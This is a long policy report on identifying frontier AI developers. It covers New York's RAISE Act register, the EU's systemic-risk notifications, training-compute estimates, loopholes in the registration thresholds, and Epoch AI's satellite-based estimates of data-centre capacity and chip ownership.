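After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is 0.073% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The office can also collect any unpaid share of the office's costs from the company.

The penalty clause applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the act never defines that term, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The intended meaning is fairly clear, but a company facing a fine could dispute it.

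A bigger threat is a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, who can sue a large developer for failing to transmit a required document. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), interprets the required documents to include the disclosure statement. If so, a company that ignored the register for a year could owe $1.365 million. That is less than 0.3% of the threshold revenue, so a large developer probably has more to fear from the publicity.

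A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), runs the register. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that its deputy director would be Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and she was still hiring for it. DIGIT must publish the list of registered developers starting on 1 January, and the first real test of the register will be which developers are missing from the list that month.

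### The EU's list of models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through society or the economy. A provider is whoever places the model on the market, usually its developer. Under Article 51, officials presume that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The EU has no revenue test.

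According to the European Commission's page *Article 52*, which gives the text as of late July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and include the information that shows this. In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computing used. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class.

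If a provider does not report a model, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out about it. The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the act, include the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. New York's office cannot add a developer that is below the thresholds, however capable its model is.

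The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. Its page on Article 52 links to guidelines on who must comply but not to a list.

A missed notification could cost a developer far more under EU law than under New York's. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in turnover, 3% is $15 million, about 41 times the total of New York's daily fine over a year.

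The two lists would be more useful together. Someone who knows a model's name could look for it on the EU's list, which should lead to its provider. New York's list would then help identify the company behind the provider's brand. With only New York's list, that person would have to work out which company the model belonged to.

### Estimating whether a model crosses the line

An outsider who suspects that a company should have registered needs to know how much computing it used, which many developers keep secret. There is a standard estimate for the kind of neural network behind today's language models:

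C = 6ND

C is the training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

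Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

A training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations is 2.4 times the EU's threshold and 24% of New York's. The provider would soon have to notify the Commission, but would not have to file anything in New York, however large its revenue. To reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the provider would have to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens.

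The EU's two weeks can start before a model crosses the 10^25 line. In the example, a company that has rented its chips and prepared 20 trillion tokens knows in advance that the model will cross, so it has to notify much earlier than if the two weeks started at the crossing. With 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, training would pass 10^25 after 9.6 days and finish after 23, so a notification sent two weeks after the crossing could arrive just after training had ended.

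For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the parameters in use. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had about 1 trillion parameters but used 32 billion at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Setting N to 32 billion gives about 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, while setting it to 1 trillion gives 9.3 × 10^25, which is about thirty times too high and just short of New York's threshold.

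The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Developers now use a lot of computing for this, and it counts towards the threshold in both the EU and New York. The EU also counts computing used to generate artificial training data. An outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 is probably good enough to act on, but an estimate of 8 × 10^25 doesn't help much in deciding whether the developer belongs on New York's register.

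### Who can stay off New York's register

If Safe Superintelligence (SSI) used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model and then released it in New York, it would be a frontier developer and would have to publish some basic information about the model and report serious incidents. It would not have to register, because its revenue is below $500 million. SSI had no revenue when Nvidia bought a stake in it. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and an ordinary minority stake does not give it control.

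The original RAISE Act might have covered SSI. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A lab as well funded as SSI could meet that definition without selling anything. Lawmakers replaced it with the revenue test to match California's law, which exempted the kind of lab that is hardest to track by other means.

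Growing companies also get some time before they have to file, because only revenue from the previous calendar year counts. A developer that had $300 million in revenue in 2026 and has $2 billion in 2027 does not have to file until January 2028.

Being based abroad is less likely to exempt a developer. Moonshot is a Chinese company, but under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, change or copy. Publishing weights that anyone in New York can download seems to fit that definition. The act also covers models that are merely operating in the state, and a bank in Manhattan could download the weights and run the model there. So if Moonshot used more than 10^26 operations for Kimi K3.1 Pro and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it should register. The model's 3 trillion parameters don't establish whether Moonshot used that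 much computing, for the reason that Kimi K2 shows.

Xiaomi would find it harder to avoid the revenue test, because all its revenue from phones and cars counts. New York could therefore require Xiaomi to register for a model while leaving out a specialist lab with a better one. The attorney general can sue a foreign company that doesn't comply, but collecting even $1 million from one with no property in the United States would be slow, and its model weights would stay online in the meantime.

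A company can most easily stay off the list by building on somebody else's model. Suppose it downloads an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^24 to adapt it. The adapted model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the company performed less than 1% of them, and the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing the company itself used. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concludes, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on others' models.

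This exemption makes sense for a hospital with a chatbot, which should not be held responsible for training it did not do. But it also covers a company that removes a model's safeguards and renames it. If the original developer is abroad and has not registered, nobody on New York's list is responsible for the altered model.

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In this example, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 operations, so 10^24 is far too few. Removing a model's safeguards generally takes far less computing than either amount.

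### Other ways of making developers report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same thresholds as New York's act, 10^26 operations and $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. California has no register, though. Developers publish these documents on their own websites and send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Someone could build a list of developers by collecting the frameworks, but without an official list to compare it with, they could easily miss a company that published nothing.

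Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the state the "test bed" for governing frontier models while the federal government does nothing. Other states have followed. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and that month the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reported that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and would check whether a company's statements about itself are true, which a register does not do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well, and finds a growing consensus on making developers follow and publish safety frameworks.

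China started earlier and for a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes most chatbots. The company has to pass a security assessment, so the filing works much like a licence. The regulator publishes a list of filed services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

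An app that runs on a model from China's list has to display the model's name and filing number, so someone who has only seen the app can find the model behind it. Neither New York's list nor the EU's offers this. But the duty to file depends on offering a service to the public in China, not on the amount of computing used, so a lab that trains a very large model and keeps it private, or sells it only abroad, does not have to file. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, attribute the differences between the Chinese, European and American systems to each one's culture, politics and economy. China's system is mainly for controlling public speech, and it is most complete in that area.

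The United States had a national reporting requirement for about 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report who owned and held the weights, how they protected them and what safety tests had found.

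Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each one. The threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. The requirement covered cloud companies that had never trained a model, whereas New York's act leaves out companies that only host models. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

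| | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | DIGIT | A list of companies |
| EU | 10^25 operations, or designation | European Commission | A list of models |
| California | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services | Documents on developers' websites |
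| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | A list of services with filing numbers |
| US federal (2023–2025) | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 a second | Department of Commerce | No list |

### Costs and trade secrets

Companies that object to the burden have a weak case against registration alone. A large developer's lawyers could put together the names, addresses and owners in a few days. The fees may cost more than the paperwork. The developers that register pay all of DIGIT's expenses, and there will be few of them. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $1 million.

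The stronger complaint is about many states doing this at once. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. New York's lawmakers have partly met this objection by copying California's definitions and by letting developers use an equivalent federal reporting system, if one ever exists, in place of the state's incident reports. But they kept a shorter deadline for those reports than California's and added the disclosure statement, which California doesn't require. States could save developers some trouble by sharing what they collect, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

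The federal government could also go to court. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a court struck down the registration section of New York's law, the state would have only what developers publish themselves, as California does.

Trade secrets are less of a problem for New York's register than for the EU's notifications. A private company may not want rivals to know who its investors are, but the New York statement contains nothing about how it trains its models. A developer notifying the Commission has to show that its model meets the condition, and may have to reveal how much computing the training took. A competitor who learned that figure and the number of parameters could use C = 6ND to estimate the amount of training data. The Commission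 can keep the figure confidential and still publish the model's name.

Even a model's name could be sensitive if the company has not announced the model. Delaying publication until release would solve this for most models, but the public would learn nothing about models that companies use only internally. New York also lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish, if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years, so investigators could still ask for the original after an accident.

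### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations exempts better models every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25, so its developer could leave New York's register while still training equally good models.

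A threshold can also cover too many developers. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will use more than 10^25 operations to train models that are nowhere near the frontier. Critics raised both problems with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) analysis of the state bills that followed.

A second paper, also from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argues for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of choosing which models to regulate by their characteristics. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, since their products also change quickly. A company covered by such a law would stay regulated even if its next model needed less computing. The difficulty is choosing the companies. New York's revenue test partly follows this approach, but it leaves out SSI.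 A test based on spending on research or computing would work better, but officials would have to see a private lab's accounts to apply it.

Lawmakers can also keep the thresholds and revise them. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation and can designate a model that falls below it. In New York, DIGIT can only recommend changes in the annual reports it must produce from January 2028, and the legislature would then have to pass them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is also a reason to let officials update the definition of who has to be transparent.

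## Identifying developers from their data centres and chips

A developer can avoid a register more easily than it can hide a large data centre. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group combines these photographs with permits and company statements to estimate each site's computing power. The results are public, and they partly replace the reports on large clusters that President Biden's 2023 order required, which went only to the government.

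After finding a data centre, researchers still have to work out who owns the chips inside and who runs models on them before they can identify the developer. The evidence for this is usually weaker than the evidence for the building itself.

### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually gets its leads on data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across sites belonging to Microsoft and to Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

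A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit application often includes the address, the facility's owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. A company has to apply even if it announces nothing, but how much the public can see varies between local governments, and even more between countries.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory:

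- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators:** plain rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, doubts that anyone could reliably find data centres in images without already having a location, because the buildings can look generic. News reports and permits are therefore important because they can provide that location.

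Images are better for checking what a company says about a known site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at a large data centre it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished the foundations. What looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

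### From fans to chips

The first quantity to estimate is cooling capacity, the amount of heat the equipment can remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts capacity from visible features, such as the number of fans and their diameter.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts the building's total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

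144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is remarkable for an estimate based on counting and measuring fans from space.

The next quantity is IT power, the electricity that the servers and networking equipment can draw. Power supplies and lighting also produce some heat, so the cooling capacity has to be divided by an overhead:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

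Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) here means the ratio of the most power the whole facility can draw to the most its IT equipment can draw. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. The cooling overhead should be between 1 and the PUE.

At Omaha, dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of at most 1.2 gives at least 175 MW of IT power, but *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's public database, lists only 79 MW for each building. Google may have installed much more cooling than its servers normally need, or may run the towers well below their nominal capacity. The permit is therefore good evidence of the size of the cooling equipment but much weaker evidence of the number of chips.

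That number comes from a third formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the IT equipment.

A building at Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, shows how the calculation works. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building 103 MW of IT power. The first racks to arrive there contained Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each of these draws 1,833 watts once its share of the server is included, or about 2,090 watts with the IT overhead, and has 2.53 times the 8-bit performance of an H100:

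103,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 49,300 chips

49,300 × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100e

The published estimate for the building is 127,000 H100e, which corresponds to about 50,000 chips.

Researchers often don't know what kind of chip a building contains, in which case Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess about the chip generation could distort an estimate more than overlooking a cooling tower would. At Omaha, Epoch AI gives three buildings the same IT power but puts their computing capacity at 40,000 H100e in the first, 48,000 in the second and 111,000 in the third, which probably opened in June 2026 and should have newer chips.

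Circular reasoning is also a risk. Epoch AI uses its estimates of who owns which chips to fill gaps in its data on data centres, but its estimate of xAI's chips is based on xAI's data centres, and its estimate for Amazon partly relies on data centres too. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only ownership estimates that have an independent basis.

### How accurate the estimates are

Judging by the specifications, a site's actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

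These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. After further analysis, they estimated more cautiously that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Standard AWS buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them, although each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

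In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised a more general objection. They argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from a picture how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists report describes this objection but argues that images can still support broad estimates. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. That range includes the published figure but is too wide to settle much by itself. The report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, so this was a sympathetic assessment. Heim and Pilz are right about images alone, and Epoch AI's better estimates also depend on other evidence.

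Epoch AI compared six sources on the power capacity of the Abilene data centre, including direct reports and the output of its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. That is about 1.4 times the 103 MW of IT power, consistent with Epoch's default power usage effectiveness (PUE).

In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said on an earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW each, the figure that Crusoe, which is building the campus, had reported earlier. Oracle and Crusoe may have been repeating the same number, but both companies know what they installed.

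Dates are harder to check than power. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete in March 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, and Epoch AI did not count them as operating until May. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them from 1 November because one of them looked in March roughly as the third had the previous September, and it expected them to take about as long to finish. Those two buildings account for a quarter of the 1.02 million H100e now listed for the site.

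### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's entry for the Omaha data centre lists Google as the owner of the chips without qualification, but gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google also rents out chips and uses them for its own products, and the cooling towers look the same in each case. In other cases a contract decides who uses the chips, and the companies often keep the details secret.

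Epoch AI therefore estimates chip users separately, using whatever evidence it has for each lab. Only SpaceXAI's figure comes mainly from adding up data centres. These are Epoch AI's figures for December 2025. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, according to the model.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figure for its power capacity |
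| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its Colossus sites |

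OpenAI has the highest median, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either could have been first.

OpenAI rents its chips, so a list of chip owners would hardly show it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. The researchers convert this into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling. They allow a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the main estimate.

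The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI widens the range because a competitor might be biased. The capacity figure also doesn't fit very well with spending, since Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips.

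Data centre estimates help gauge Anthropic's computing capacity. Amazon had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), at a campus in Indiana that many reports say it built for Anthropic. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, may bring the combined total to between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

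Google DeepMind is hard to estimate for the opposite reason. Its parent owns a huge number of chips, and outsiders have to guess how many the lab gets. Epoch AI begins with about 5 million H100e in Google's ownership, of which it thinks 69% were installed and running, or 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business. Some of that counts as DeepMind's, because business customers use its Gemini models through the cloud. The researchers guess that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

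(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

46% × 3.42 million ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The lab's overall share is plausibly anywhere from 32% to 67%. Better satellite images would do very little to narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips.

Meta has the same problem, since it also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's running chips at 33% to 80%, a range it admits is "vibe-sy". The ranges in the table come from sampling many combinations of these inputs, so they are only as reliable as the guesses about each one.

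SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis that its parent has described in some detail. But Epoch AI gives a slightly different figure in its documentation, 635,000 H100e with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. Estimates for later dates must also exclude the chips that SpaceX rents to others. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips, and part of Colossus 2.

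A change of user like this can also introduce errors into historical records. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres over time lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when xAI was running it, apparently because the table shows the current user beside every date. An investigator who traced something that happened in 2024 to that building could blame the wrong developer.

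Two labs with equal totals may also control different amounts of computing. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the lab may be unable to move those chips to research. Including or excluding these chips could change the estimates for the two labs by roughly 10 to 25%. Epoch AI includes them for Anthropic, which pays for the computing, and tries to exclude them for OpenAI, which had a different arrangement with Microsoft.

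Capacity also does not show what a lab has trained. If OpenAI used all of Abilene for one training run, with each H100e running at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, the run would reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations in about three days. OpenAI could instead use the same chips to serve ChatGPT users. A regulator could use the capacity estimate to decide which companies to question, but would still need their records to find out whether a particular model exceeded the threshold.

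### How much of the world's computing is in the database

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It estimates the world total from chip sales, so that total is uncertain, as is the amount of capacity it has found. Its estimates for China exclude smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's coverage of data centres has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's computing. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44%, and by late November Epoch AI covered 99, with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The 13 sites added since September raised the share by only about two percentage points, partly because companies kept installing new chips.

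The missing half probably differs from the half in the database, because the researchers look for the largest sites first, concentrate on those that opened in 2024 or later, and know the United States best. A developer that trained its models in many smaller or older buildings, or in a country with few public permits, would be harder to track this way.

China is the most important test of whether the method works abroad. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. AI servers produce too much heat for so few towers, so the researchers excluded that zone. Four apparently complete buildings remained, with enough cooling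 for an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when something moves between the moments a satellite records different colours. Three buildings seemed to be operating. A local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet in use.

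A cooling system's capacity doesn't show how full the building is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces its estimates using a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. This lowers the 286 MW figure to about 216 MW, or 170 MW without the fourth building. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales and an assumed four-month delay before installation to estimate that the other three buildings held 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

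A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which would reduce the figure to about 5.5%. Even the top of Horinger's range is below 10% of that capacity, so the gap between the two sites is large despite the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate.

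The study is much less informative about who is developing models there. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably has many different users, and Epoch AI names Huawei as the chips' owner but doesn't name a user. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes 123,000 H100e of chips at a larger site in the same region as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI's estimates of chip users don't yet include any Chinese lab, so there is no separate total to check either site against.

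## Projects that outside observers can miss

Epoch AI's database of data centres covers about 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity. The rest is probably mostly smaller and older sites doing ordinary work, but a serious AI project could be running at one of them. Outsiders might overlook the building, fail to find out who owns the chips, or know the owner but not the customer.

### How the signs fade as a facility shrinks

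*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can be before outsiders can no longer recognise it. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, wanted to know whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI, but their results matter just as much to someone who only wants a complete list of projects.

A facility with 100,000 H100e draws roughly 100 MW, about as much as one building at Abilene, and would be difficult to hide. A facility with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW and still needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

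A facility with 1,000 H100e doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes on the roof or beside the building that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A facility with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container, with the kind of air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The table also shows how long a facility of each size would take to reach the EU's and New York's thresholds if each H100e ran at 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit performance.

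| Size (H100e) | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on a small building | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 79 years |

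Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal facilities down to about 10,000 H100e and that detection gets much harder below that. This is fairly reassuring about single sites, because one with 1,000 H100e would be hard to spot but far too slow to train a frontier model from scratch.

The 10,000 figure rests on one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one researcher with public images.

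The limit also depends on heat, so it changes as chips become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,454 watts, including its share of the other IT equipment, so 10 MW can run about 6,900 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 needs about 2,080 watts but counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the same power provides about 12,000 H100e.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

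### Why a good detector still raises false alarms

Someone looking for unannounced facilities has to check a lot of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Suppose there are 20,000 candidates and 10 of them are undeclared AI facilities. A detector recognises 90% of the AI facilities and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings, which would be very good for small sites:

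Real finds: 90% × 10 = 9

False alarms: 5% × 19,990 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

An investigator would have to check about 112 buildings for each real facility. With only 1,000 candidates, as there might be above 10 MW, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms, and 15% of all alarms would be real. Large facilities are easier to find partly because they have fewer lookalikes.

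If electricity records were used as a second check, and were equally accurate with unrelated errors, applying them to the 1,009 flagged buildings would leave about 8 real facilities and 50 false alarms. But the errors are probably related. A hospital with large chillers also draws power all night, so both checks could flag it by mistake. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW.

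### Chips without a known owner

Observers can count chips without finding the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to individual companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to others.

These figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), not physical chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, counts as about 0.15 H100e. A million H100e could be 400,000 B200s or nearly 7 million H20s.

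The traced part matches the holdings of seven companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners, including Google and Amazon, held 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave held the other 1.4 million.

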